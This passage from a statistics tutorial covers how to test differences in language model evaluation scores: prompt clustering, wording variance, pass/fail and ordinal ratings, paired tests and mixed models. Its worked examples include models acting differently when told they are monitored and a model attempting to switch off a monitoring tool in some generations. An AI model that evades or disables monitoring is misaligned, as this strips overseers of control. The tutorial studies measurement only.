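Shared prompts can also cause false positives when the researcher is counting something else. In Helm and Priebe's simulated market research, the false positive rates above 80% came from the sign test, which counts how many shoppers prefer each message, and the Wilcoxon test, which also uses the sizes of the preferences. Both tests treat the shopper as the unit, although all the shoppers had read the same two sets of sneaker paraphrases.

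For the three smaller Mistral models, the sign test's false positive rate rose with the number of shoppers. With five paraphrases per message, it was 18% to 27% for ten shoppers and 54% to 65% for 50. The design effect predicts roughly this pattern if we treat each shopper as a generation and each set of paraphrases as a prompt. A correlation of 0.2 between shoppers' preferences would give rates of about 24% and 55%. One small Qwen model never produced a false positive, but only because it answered "yes" to everything.

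Helm and Priebe also offer a proof that the sign test fails (Theorem 1), but it has a gap. In their equations, the probability that a shopper says yes depends on the shopper, on a shift that paraphrase j causes in all shoppers, and on a further shift specific to that shopper and paraphrase. Message B has the same shifts as message A, plus an effect of the message itself. If the messages are equally persuasive, that effect is zero, so the shared shift cancels and each shopper is exactly as likely to say yes to A as to B.

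Any preference a shopper then shows comes from generation noise, which is independent across shoppers. The sign test is valid in that situation if it leaves out ties. The theorem is also stated for as few as two shoppers and any significance threshold. But with two shoppers, the smallest possible p-value of a two-sided sign test is 0.5, so the test cannot produce a false positive at the 5% level.

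The published equations describe a crossed design, in which the two messages share the same shifts, but the experiment was nested because its two sets contained different paraphrases, each with its own shift. One set might include several phrasings that make shoppers more willing to buy, and the difference between the sets would then push most shoppers in the same direction. The equations need separate shifts for the two messages to describe this. The measured false positive rates don't depend on the theorem, and the theorem's main conclusion holds for the nested case with enough shoppers.

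To compare sneakers with boots, a researcher can make each paraphrase a template in which only the product changes, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of" followed by either word. This design is better because much of the effect of the phrasing cancels out. Some phrasings may still suit one product better than the other, but a test that uses the paraphrase as its unit can account for that.

### When each condition has a single wording

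So far, the prompts have been the tasks given to the model. If the condition is also a piece of text, as with Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's observer prompts, its wording is another source of variation. Results from the sentence "this conversation is monitored" may not hold for other wordings, which matters if the researcher wants to know about monitoring in general.

If V is the variance of the average score across different wordings of the same condition, then using K wordings per condition adds 2V/K to the variance of the difference in means. Adding more prompts or generations does not reduce this term. When K is 1, the researcher observes only the sum of the condition's effect and the effect of its wording, and no statistical test can separate them. The researcher also can't estimate V from the data, because the wording never varies within a condition.

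Even a small V can substantially raise the false positive rate. In the crossed example with 20 prompts, setting V to 0.01, or 1% of the total variance of the scores, raises the pooled test's false positive rate for a claim about monitoring in general from 9% to 28%. A test that handled the 20 prompts correctly would still have a rate of about 20%. With 1,000 prompts, both rates would exceed 80%, because either test would detect the small difference between two particular texts almost every time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulations, where confidence intervals that ignored the choice of prompt wording and LLM judge became less reliable as the number of test items grew.

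Psychologists face this problem when they use one person to represent a category. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) discusses experiments on whether jurors believe child witnesses less than adults. Most of these experiments showed jurors one child and one adult who gave the same testimony, and their results were contradictory. An experiment with 14 witnesses in each of three age groups found that credibility varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between the age groups. The earlier results conflicted because each study had mainly tested whether one particular child was more convincing than one particular adult.

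Wells and Windschitl argue that such a study has an effective sample size of one, however many participants it has. They also suggest that naming the actual examples makes the problem easier to see. In the monitoring experiment, the data can support the claim that this particular sentence raised the average rating. Supporting the claim that monitoring raises it would require several sentences about monitoring and several about something else for comparison.

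Wording can have a large effect on a language model's output. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared supposedly equivalent versions of an instruction for classifying text, and an ANOVA gave an F of 32.3 on 4 and 95 degrees of freedom. Restructuring the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions, while replacing words with synonyms moved them by only about three. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's five observer prompts gave an F of about 20 for message length, with the same degrees of freedom. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but an F of about 20 doesn't rule out wording as the explanation.

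*Read and Ignore* (2026) tested models as agents, which work on a task over many turns without further instructions. In an education scenario with ten runs per prompt, a Qwen model said that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. A researcher comparing two conditions who had used one of these rewordings for the first and the other for the second would have found the largest possible difference. However, each model's general pattern of behavior stayed the same under every rewording.

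Wording doesn't always matter this much. When Messing tried four versions of the prompt on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. In safety ratings, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the overall score, compared with 43.8% for the choice of LLM judge. A researcher can't know in advance how much wording will matter, and can't find out from repeated generations with one wording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) likewise argues that agreement between repeated runs of an LLM judge supports conclusions only about the same prompt and model.

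Adding wordings works only if they all express the same condition. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion to a judge's instructions as a different instrument. Similarly, "your answers may be used to retrain you" would be a poor paraphrase of "this conversation is monitored", because it adds a consequence.

One wording per condition is enough when the claim is about those exact wordings. A company choosing between two finished system prompts, for example, doesn't need to know whether a paraphrase would have done better. Wording also can't explain a difference between conditions when the conditions are temperatures or model versions and the same prompts run under both.

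## What non-normal scores do to the tests

Language model scores rarely follow a normal distribution. Pass/fail scores take only two values, judges usually give whole-number ratings, and refusals can split the ratings of one prompt into two clusters. However, Welch's t-test and ANOVA mainly require the sample means to be roughly normally distributed, which can happen even when the individual scores are far from normal.

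### The central limit theorem

According to the central limit theorem, the distribution of the mean of n independent scores gets closer to normal as n grows, whatever the distribution of the scores, as long as their variance is finite. Any score with a fixed minimum and maximum has finite variance. If a model passes a test half the time, the mean of 20 pass/fail scores has 21 possible values, and their probabilities already follow a bell curve quite closely.

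How many scores are enough depends largely on skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative for one with a long left tail. Averaging n scores divides the skewness by √n. For the model that refuses one time in ten, where a refusal scores 0 and other responses average 8, individual ratings have a skewness of −2.3. The mean of ten ratings has a skewness of −0.7, and the mean of 100 has −0.2.

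If two conditions have the same score distribution and the same number of generations, the skewness of their means cancels when we subtract one mean from the other. With 40 generations in one condition and 10 in the other, the difference in means has about a fifth of the skewness of a single score. The skewness also doesn't cancel if only one condition triggers refusals.

Using the t distribution also requires that the estimated standard error vary independently of the sample mean. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that this is true of normal scores but not of pass/fail scores. It isn't true of the ratings with refusals either. In 35% of samples of ten, the model never refuses. The sample mean is then about 8 instead of the true 7.2, and the standard deviation is about 0.67 instead of 2.5, so the 95% confidence interval typically runs from 7.5 to 8.5. Across all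 samples of ten, the interval misses the true mean about a third of the time, compared with about 8% for samples of 50.

### Why normality tests are a poor guide

Some researchers first run a normality test, such as the Shapiro–Wilk test, and switch from a t-test to a rank test if the scores fail it. In small samples, a normality test can easily miss an important feature of the scores, such as occasional refusals. A sample of ten ratings that happens to include no refusals looks roughly normal, but such samples give the most misleading intervals.

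In large samples, normality tests detect departures from normality that do no harm. Whole-number ratings are never exactly normal, so a test with enough ratings will reject normality. It would do so overwhelmingly for 1,000 ratings spread evenly from 1 to 10, although their mean would be almost perfectly normally distributed.

The procedure also leaves the research question to chance, because t-tests and rank tests compare different quantities. *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes* found that many neurology trials tested an assumption of their statistical model before deciding how to test for a treatment effect. It calls this practice invalid and compares it to checking normality before choosing between a t-test and a rank test. A researcher usually knows in advance whether a score is pass/fail, bounded or long-tailed, and can choose the test on that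 basis.

### Pass/fail scores and rare behavior

The mean of a set of pass/fail scores is the pass rate, which is usually what the researcher wants to know. If the true rate is p, the variance is p(1 − p), so conditions with different rates generally have different variances. Welch's test allows for unequal variances and works well when passes and failures are both common, but it is less reliable when either is rare. A behavior that occurs 5% of the time gives scores with a skewness of 4.1, and a small sample may not contain it.

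Suppose a model tries to switch off a monitoring tool in 0 of 50 generations under one system prompt and in 5 of 50 under another. The rates are 0 and 0.10, and the sample variances are 0 and 0.0918. Welch's test gives:

t = 0.10 / √(0/50 + 0.0918/50) = 2.33

With 49 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.02.

Fisher's exact test takes the total of five attempts as given. If the system prompt made no difference, the attempts would be equally likely to fall in any five of the 100 generations. The probability that all five fall under the second prompt is:

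(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.028

Doubling this to include the opposite split gives a p-value of 0.056.

The two p-values differ mainly because Fisher's test is conservative. With five attempts and two equal groups, it can only give p-values of 0.056, 0.36 or 1, so no split of the attempts would be significant. If the true rate were 5% under both prompts, Fisher's test would give a false positive only 0.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for Welch's. The zero variance of the first sample explains little of the gap, because using the combined rate of 5% for both conditions barely changes the standard error and still gives a p-value of 0.02.

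Welch's test does much worse when the sample sizes are very different. Suppose the true rate of attempts is 5% under both prompts, but the researcher has 200 generations from one and 20 from the other. The smaller sample contains no attempts 36% of the time. Its estimated variance is then zero, and Welch's test almost always gives a significant result, so its false positive rate is also about 36%. For 10 attempts in 200 generations against 0 in 20, Welch's p-value is 0.001 and Fisher's is 0.60. With three or more conditions, one condition with no attempts has an infinite weight in Welch's ANOVA, and the test cannot run.

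### How many scores are enough?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue against relying on the central limit theorem when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. To test the usual methods, they drew 100 true pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, or 80,000 in total. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

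The standard 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contained the true pass rate an average of 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Coverage varies widely with the true pass rate. With 100 questions, the standard interval's exact coverage is 94.3% when the true rate is 50%, but only 87.7% when it is 95%. If a model gets every question right, the standard interval has zero width, even though the true rate is still uncertain.

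For a single pass rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself. With 100 questions and a true rate of 95%, the interval contains the true rate about 96.6% of the time. For a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, it runs from 84% to 100%.

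The Bayesian method starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. After s passes and f failures, the updated distribution for the rate is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). For the monitoring tool, this gives a 98.7% probability that the true rate of attempts is higher under the second prompt. Fisher's test gives less support to that conclusion because it corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extremely conservative starting assumptions, according to a result that Bowyer and colleagues cite.

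The main simulations favor the Bayesian method because they draw the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues used other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide in small samples, but their coverage was generally at least as good as that of the standard intervals.

Bowyer and colleagues are too quick to dismiss intervals based on the t distribution, which are closer to what Welch's test uses. These intervals had better coverage for the difference between two models, but were more than 1 unit wide in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues call them useless because the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true value. That is true of a single pass rate, but a difference between two rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1.

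Miller, by contrast, considers the central limit theorem sufficient for any evaluation with many questions and scores of finite variance. He suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference between models takes 969 questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the standard methods work with thousands of questions. They are concerned about small, specialized benchmarks, such as a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and about large benchmarks that researchers divide into small parts.

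For pass/fail scores, the reliability of the standard methods depends less on the number of questions than on the count of the rarer outcome. In one of Miller's examples, a model passes 83.6% of the 164 questions in HumanEval, a coding test, so it fails about 27. The standard interval for the pass rate (77.9% to 89.3%) is close to the Wilson interval (77.2% to 88.5%). But if a model fails 3 of 1,000 questions, the standard interval for its failure rate extends below zero, while the Wilson interval is 0.1% to 0.9%. As a rough guide, the standard methods are reasonable if each condition has at least ten passes and ten failures.

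These numbers apply to independent scores. For the prompt-population question, 20 prompts with 50 generations each give 20 independent prompt means, so the central limit theorem applies with n = 20, not 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in related groups. In small samples, even the standard interval with a correction for clustering had poor coverage, and only a Bayesian model of the groups did well.

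### Ratings near the end of the scale

Ratings from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 can't include extreme outliers. If they are spread over the middle of the scale, the mean of a few dozen ratings has a nearly normal distribution, and Welch's test and ANOVA work well. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* (2023) found in simulations that t-tests and similar methods were robust on rating scales but had modestly less power than on continuous scores. It suggests making samples about 25% larger to compensate.

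Problems arise when many ratings reach the top or bottom of the scale. *Robustness of statistical methods* notes that in an earlier simulation, presented as a test of ordinal data (ordered categories), the standard tests failed when the scores were most concentrated at one end.

A limit on the scale also hides real differences. Suppose the quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 9.5 in one condition and 10.5 in the other, but the judge can't give more than 10. Ignoring rounding, the mean ratings would be 9.3 and 9.8, so a difference of one point would shrink to half a point. The means still describe the ratings, but the difference between them understates the difference in quality. The condition nearer the limit also has a smaller variance, so Welch's ANOVA gives it more weight. If only one or two of its ratings fall below 10, that weight is very unreliable.

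### Refusals and long responses

When a model sometimes refuses, its ratings have two peaks. A mean of 7.2 for a model that refuses one time in ten is neither the rating of a refusal nor that of a typical answer. Welch's test can still compare the means if each condition has enough refusals, but a lower mean could come from more refusals, worse answers or both. Comparing the refusal rates first and then the ratings of the full answers is usually more informative, although the second comparison covers only the requests the model accepted.

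Response lengths often have a long right tail because a few responses are many times longer than the rest. The tail slows the sample mean's approach to a normal distribution as the sample grows. This matters most for Welch's ANOVA, which is sensitive to skewed scores. A maximum length causes a different problem because every response that reaches it gets the same score.

Taking logarithms of the lengths usually makes them much less skewed, but a t-test on the logarithms compares geometric means instead of ordinary means. For many length distributions, the geometric mean is close to the median. Suppose the logarithms are normal, and responses in condition A have a median of 200 words and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, while those in condition B have a median of 180 words and a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary mean is 297 words in B and only 227 in A, despite B's lower median,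 because B has more very long responses. A company that pays by the word needs the ordinary mean, while a researcher interested in the typical response may prefer to compare medians or logarithms.

### What rank tests compare

The Mann–Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, is the usual alternative to a t-test for non-normal scores. It compares every generation in one condition with every generation in the other and counts how often each condition scores higher, with a tie counting as half for each. If the two distributions are identical, each condition's count should be about half the number of comparisons. The test ignores how much higher a score is, so its result can differ from that of a comparison of means.

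Suppose two conditions have 200 generations each, with these numbers of responses at each rating:

| Condition | 0 (refusal) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 7.0 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 6.4 |

Welch's test favors A, with a p-value of 0.01. The Mann–Whitney test favors B, with a p-value far below 0.001, because B scores higher in 65% of the comparisons. Both results are correct, since B gives better answers when it answers but refuses a fifth of the time. The choice between A and B depends on how much a refusal matters.

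The blog post *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) makes this argument more generally. A rank test weighs gains at some ratings against losses at others without any information about how much each rating matters, although people often say that rank tests make weaker assumptions. According to the post, rank tests are reasonable when a treatment can plausibly move scores in only one direction.

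With three or more conditions, the equivalent of ANOVA is the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and compares the average rank of each condition. Its results can conflict with pairwise Mann–Whitney tests. Suppose condition A's ratings are evenly divided among 2, 4 and 9, B's among 1, 6 and 8, and C's among 3, 5 and 7, so all three means are 5. A scores higher than B in five-ninths of comparisons, and B scores higher than C, and C higher than A, equally often. With 300 generations per condition, each pairwise test would give a p-value of about 0.02, but the Kruskal–Wallis test would find no difference because the three average ranks are equal.

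For pass/fail scores, a rank test adds almost nothing to Welch's test. In the monitoring-tool example, the Mann–Whitney test without a continuity correction gives a p-value of 0.02, as does Welch's test.

Rank tests also require independent scores. In the nested example where the pooled t-test had a false positive rate of 47%, a pooled Mann–Whitney test on normal scores would have a rate of about 46%, because generations of the same prompt have similar ranks as well as similar scores.

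This limits what a rank test can fix in *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). They asked six models to answer as people from the United States, Mexico or Chile and rate 12 emotions in four situations on a scale from 1 to 6, with 190 generations per prompt. The ratings were so uniform that ANOVA didn't work, so they used the Mann–Whitney test. One of their main comparisons is between emotions that bring people together, such as friendliness, and emotions that assert the self, such as pride. For each nationality, this comparison has 16 prompts of each kind (four emotions in four situations), however many times each prompt is run. A Mann–Whitney test on the individual generations can't show whether the result would hold for other situations.

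### Are ratings really numbers?

A mean rating treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. But ratings may be only ordinal, meaning that 5 is better than 4 but not by any particular amount. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles in three psychology journals and found that every one that analyzed ordinal data had treated the ratings as equally spaced numbers. They showed that this can produce false positives, hide real differences and reverse the order of two groups.

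They recommend an ordered-probit model, which assumes that each rating comes from a normally distributed underlying quality, divided by thresholds into the categories of the scale. Suppose the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and two conditions have the same underlying mean of 4. If their standard deviations are 0.5 and 2, their mean ratings are 4.0 and 3.7, because the scale cuts off more of the wider distribution at the top than at the bottom. With enough generations, Welch's test would give a significant difference in mean ratings even though the underlying means are equal. If the second condition's underlying mean were 4.2, its mean rating would be 3.8, still lower than the first condition's despite its higher underlying mean.

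Welch's test and an ordered-probit model can give opposite results on real data. The tutorial *Ordinal Models* compares viewers' ratings of two movies. In Welch's test, the second movie's mean rating is significantly higher, by 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.23). In an ordered-probit model with separate variances, its underlying mean is significantly lower, by 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31). The tutorial describes this example as cherry-picked and says that nobody knows how often such disagreements occur.

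The ordered-probit answer isn't obviously better. Kruschke's blog post *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018) gives another pair of movies on which the methods disagree. A reader objected that they would choose the movie with the lower underlying mean, since it differed mainly in having more ratings of 4 and fewer of 1. Kruschke replied that both the underlying mean and the spread of the ratings matter when judging quality.

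Refusals can cause the same problem. Suppose condition A has 70% of its ratings at 5, 10% at 4 and 20% at 1, the rating for a refusal. Condition B has 70% at 5, 28% at 4 and 2% at 1. B is clearly better, with a mean rating of 4.64 compared with 4.10. But an ordered-probit model with separate variances fits A's refusals by giving A a much wider distribution. To keep 70% of A's ratings at 5, that distribution must also have a higher mean, so the model puts A's underlying mean above B's by two of B's standard deviations. The model assumes a single bell curve, which is a poor description of a mixture of refusals and full answers.

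Researchers still disagree about whether to treat ordinal scores as ordinary numbers. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) defends doing so, though in factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind many questionnaire items. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) offer a practical guide to ordinal models, and *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues for them in research on how people use computers.

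Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, suggest looking at the whole distributions before comparing any summary statistic. For each rating, a researcher can calculate the share of responses at or below it. If one condition's share is never higher than the other's, and is lower for at least one rating, that condition has the higher mean whatever the true spacing between ratings. Condition B passes this check against A, so uneven steps in the scale can't change the order of their means. B has 2% of its ratings at 1, compared with 20% for A, and both have 30% at 4 or below.

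If one group has a larger share of scores at or above some levels but a smaller share at or above others, the order of the means can depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. In an invented example from Schnuerch and colleagues, 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The students have the higher mean, 3.62 compared with 2.75, and a t-test and a rank test would both lead to the conclusion that they are sadder. But 30 Marines are always sad, compared with 20 students. The order of the means would reverse if "always" counted as 14 or more instead of 5, with the other values unchanged. That value might seem absurd for comparing average sadness but not for finding people in serious distress.

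## Tests that take the prompt as the unit

The simplest way to handle shared prompts is to average each prompt's generations under each condition and then test the averages. In the monitoring experiment, this turns 400 ratings into 40 averages, two for each of the 20 prompts.

The choice of test depends on the design. In a nested design, the averages form two independent samples, so the researcher can run Welch's t-test on them, with the number of prompts as the sample size. In a crossed design, each prompt has an average under both conditions. The researcher subtracts one from the other and runs a paired t-test on the differences:

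t = d̄ / (s_d / √P), with P − 1 degrees of freedom

Here d̄ is the mean difference, s_d is the standard deviation of the differences and P is the number of prompts. With R generations of each prompt under each condition, the differences have an average variance of 2D + 2W/R, where D is the prompt-by-condition variance and W is the within-prompt variance. Dividing by P gives 2D/P + 2W/(PR), the variance needed to answer the prompt-population question. The test therefore accounts for generation noise without estimating it separately. The two conditions don't need equal variances, because the test uses only the differences.

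### Six prompts and five p-values

Suppose the researcher repeats the monitoring experiment on a small scale, with six prompts and five generations of each under both conditions. Condition A is unmonitored and condition B is monitored. Ratings of the same prompt under the same condition have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the averages are:

| Prompt | Mean under A | Mean under B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
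| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 5.67 | 6.50 | 0.83 |

Five analyses of these ratings all estimate the same difference of 0.83, but their p-values range from 0.58 to less than one in a million:

| Analysis | Standard error | t | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welch's test on the prompt means | 1.47 | 0.57 | 10 | 0.58 |
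| Pooled Welch's test on all 60 ratings | 0.62 | 1.34 | 58 | 0.19 |
| Exact sign-flip test on the six differences | – | – | – | 0.03 |
| Paired t-test on the six differences | 0.167 | 5.00 | 5 | 0.004 |
| Fixed-prompt test | 0.129 | 6.45 | 48 | 0.00000005 |

The paired t-test addresses the prompt-population question. If these six prompts are a fair sample, the monitoring sentence probably raises ratings on similar prompts by between 0.40 and 1.26 points (95% confidence interval). The sign-flip test, explained below, addresses nearly the same question but requires weaker assumptions.

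The fixed-prompt test asks only about these six prompts, so it needs to allow only for generation noise:

t = d̄ / √(2s_w² / (PR)), with 2P(R − 1) degrees of freedom

Here s_w², the average variance among generations of the same prompt under the same condition, is 0.25. Monitoring almost certainly raised the average rating on these six prompts.

Welch's test on the prompt means loses power in this experiment because it treats the gap between a prompt that scores 2 and one that scores 9 as noise, even though both conditions used the same prompts. If the two conditions had used different prompts, Welch's test would have been the right one. Its p-value of 0.58 would then have been correct, since a difference of 0.83 is small compared with the differences between prompts.

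The pooled test doesn't suit either question. In this crossed experiment it is wasteful for the same reason, and in a nested one it would overstate the evidence. If each cell (one prompt under one condition) had 100 generations, with the same means and spread, the pooled p-value would fall below 0.00000001, while Welch's test on the prompt means would still give 0.58.

### How much pairing helps

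Pairing helps more the more strongly the prompt means are correlated between the two conditions. If the means have equal variance under both conditions and a correlation of r, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a fraction r. In the six-prompt example the correlation is 0.99, so pairing removes nearly all of the variance. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of different frontier models, which implies a reduction of 30% to 70%. The correlation will probably be higher between two versions of one model's system prompt than between two different models.

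Miller calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free", but understates it in one example. With a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5, he says that pairing lowers the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. The covariance is 1/24, and his formula subtracts twice that from 1/6, which leaves 1/12, a reduction of half. The same error affects his sample-size example, where detecting a three-point difference should take about 727 questions, not 969.

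### Three or more conditions

Repeated-measures ANOVA extends the paired t-test to more conditions. It splits the variation among the prompt averages into a part for prompts, a part for conditions and a residual, which is what remains after subtracting each prompt's overall level and each condition's overall effect. With K conditions, the test statistic is:

F = (mean square for conditions) / (residual mean square), with K − 1 and (P − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom

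For the six prompts, the sums of squares are 64.4 for prompts, 2.08 for conditions and 0.42 for the residual. F is 2.08 / (0.42/5), or 25, which is the square of the paired t of 5. An ordinary one-way ANOVA on the same averages would add the 64.4 for prompts to the residual sum of squares in the denominator of F.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, applied this method to six small open models that had each answered the same 1,497 multiple-choice questions once. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. A one-way ANOVA that ignored the questions gave an F of 2.90 and a p-value of 0.013, while repeated-measures ANOVA gave an F of 4.45 and a p-value of 0.0005. Pairing the answers by question mattered less when comparing two models at a time. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without it,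 and three of those five remained significant after Holm's correction.

Mandujano Reyes also recommends checking pass/fail results with the Friedman test, which ranks the models within each question, and found that it agreed closely with the ANOVA. That agreement adds no evidence, because when every score is 0 or 1, ranking the models within a question only rescales their scores, and both tests use the same sums of squares. The published F of 4.45 is enough to calculate the published Friedman statistic of 22.2.

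With three or more conditions, repeated-measures ANOVA assumes that the difference between two conditions has the same variance across prompts, whichever two are compared. This could easily fail if two system prompts are near-copies and a third is very different. The Greenhouse–Geisser correction, which most statistics packages offer, adjusts for this by lowering the degrees of freedom. Alternatively, one can run a paired t-test on each pair of conditions and apply Holm's correction. Each test uses only the differences for its own pair, so it doesn't need the variances to be equal across pairs.

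### Cluster-robust standard errors

Averaging is less convenient when prompts come in groups of different sizes, or when the researcher wants to fit a regression to the individual scores. Cluster-robust standard errors leave the estimate as it is and correct only its uncertainty. For the mean s̄ of n scores that fall into clusters, Miller's formula is equivalent to:

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over clusters of [Σ over scores in the cluster of (s − s̄)]²

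To calculate the clustered standard error, the researcher subtracts the overall mean from every score, adds up the deviations within each cluster, squares each total, adds the squares, divides by n² and takes the square root. If scores in a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative deviations mostly cancel within each total, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they rise and fall together, the totals are large and so is the standard error. The formula assumes that clusters are independent of one another, but not that scores within a cluster are related in any particular way.

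Miller applied the clustered standard error to results from Anthropic's models on three tests. The largest correction was for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, 3.05 times as large. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios apply to one model's average score. To compare two models on the same questions, Miller applies the formula to the differences between their scores, and the ratio may be quite different.

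With repeated generations, each prompt is a cluster that contains its generations from both conditions, so the correction keeps the benefit of pairing. For the six prompts, the basic formula gives a standard error of 0.152. Multiplying by √(P/(P − 1)), a common small-sample correction, gives 0.167, the same as in the paired t-test. Treating the 12 combinations of prompt and condition as separate clusters would give a standard error of 1.34, because the formula would no longer account for the prompts that the two conditions share.

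If some prompts are related, each group of related prompts should be one cluster. Anthropic recommends clustering on the "unit of randomization", such as the passage in a reading test. Ten paraphrases of one request would likewise form one cluster.

### Mixed models

A mixed model describes every source of variation explicitly. It treats the average effect of the condition as a fixed quantity to estimate, and the differences between prompts as random draws whose variance it estimates. In the notation of the R package lme4, the model for a crossed experiment is:

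score ~ condition + (1 + condition | prompt)

Inside the parentheses, "1" gives each prompt its own baseline (a random intercept), and "condition" gives each prompt its own effect of the condition (a random slope). These correspond to the prompt effects and prompt-by-condition effects in the previous section.

To fit the model, the software searches for the variances that make the observed scores most probable. It then uses them to weight the prompts. Roughly, the difference for prompt j gets a weight of:

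1 / (2D + W/R_Aj + W/R_Bj)

R_Aj and R_Bj are the numbers of generations of prompt j under the two conditions. In a balanced experiment, where every cell has the same number of generations, all the weights are equal. The model then gives the same estimate as averaging and, with random slopes and suitable degrees of freedom, the same test. For the six prompts, both give a t of 5 on 5 degrees of freedom. Lin notes this equivalence and advises researchers not to dismiss averaging just because it is simpler.

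The two methods can differ when some prompts have many more usable generations than others. The mixed model gives less weight to a prompt with two generations, whereas averaging weights every prompt equally. But if D is large compared with W/R, the mixed model's weights are nearly equal, and averaging loses little.

Mixed models are most useful for more complicated designs. Messing's mixed model for evaluations has random effects for test items, prompt wordings and several of their interactions, and fixed effects for temperature and language model. A single set of averages would not account for items and wordings at once.

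### Leaving out the random slope

Many researchers include only a random intercept, which in lme4 is (1 | prompt). This assumes that the condition has the same effect on every prompt. Any real variation in the effect goes into the residual, as if it were noise that more generations would average out.

For the six prompts, the intercept-only model gives a t of 6.26 on 53 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.00000007. This is almost the same result as the fixed-prompt test gives, but a reader who sees "random effect for prompt" would probably take it as evidence about prompts in general.

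The intercept-only model can produce more false positives than pooling. The previous section's example has 20 prompts and variances of 0.6 between prompts, 0.1 for prompt-by-condition effects and 0.3 within prompts. With ten generations per cell, the intercept-only model has a false positive rate of about 31% for the prompt-population question, compared with 9% for the pooled test. Removing the differences between easy and hard prompts makes the standard error smaller, and without a slope the model doesn't account for how the condition effect varies between prompts. The model's false positive rate is 19% with five generations per cell and 72% with 100. With one generation per cell it is the intended 5%, because the slopes can't be distinguished from the generation noise and the residual correctly includes both.

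The statistical model that Mandujano Reyes recommends has no slope, which is harmless for his data because each language model answered each question once. With repeated generations, a researcher would need to add a slope to avoid understating the standard error. Leaving out the intercept for each question makes the standard error too large. When Mandujano Reyes fitted intercepts only for subject areas, such as law or physics, the standard error for comparing two language models was 0.0157. Adding an intercept for each question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 of the paired test.

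Some recent studies omit the random slope where it matters. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) tested whether two models change their responses when the system prompt describes a neurodivergent user. Its mixed model has a random intercept for each query but no random slope for the condition. One system prompt made responses 84 tokens longer on average, with a p-value below 10⁻⁹. Because each query has responses from both models, that p-value may overstate the evidence that the effect would hold for other queries.

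Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether models rate a statement as more true after seeing it repeatedly in a simulated news feed. They collected 336,000 ratings of only 100 statements. They first ran a statement-level regression on each statement's average rating. In three of the four models, repetition raised truth ratings, and more so for statements that had low ratings to begin with. Their main mixed model has random intercepts for statements and feeds but no random slope for repetition, even though the regression showed that the effect varies between statements. Its standard errors for the effect of repetition are therefore probably too small for claims about other statements.

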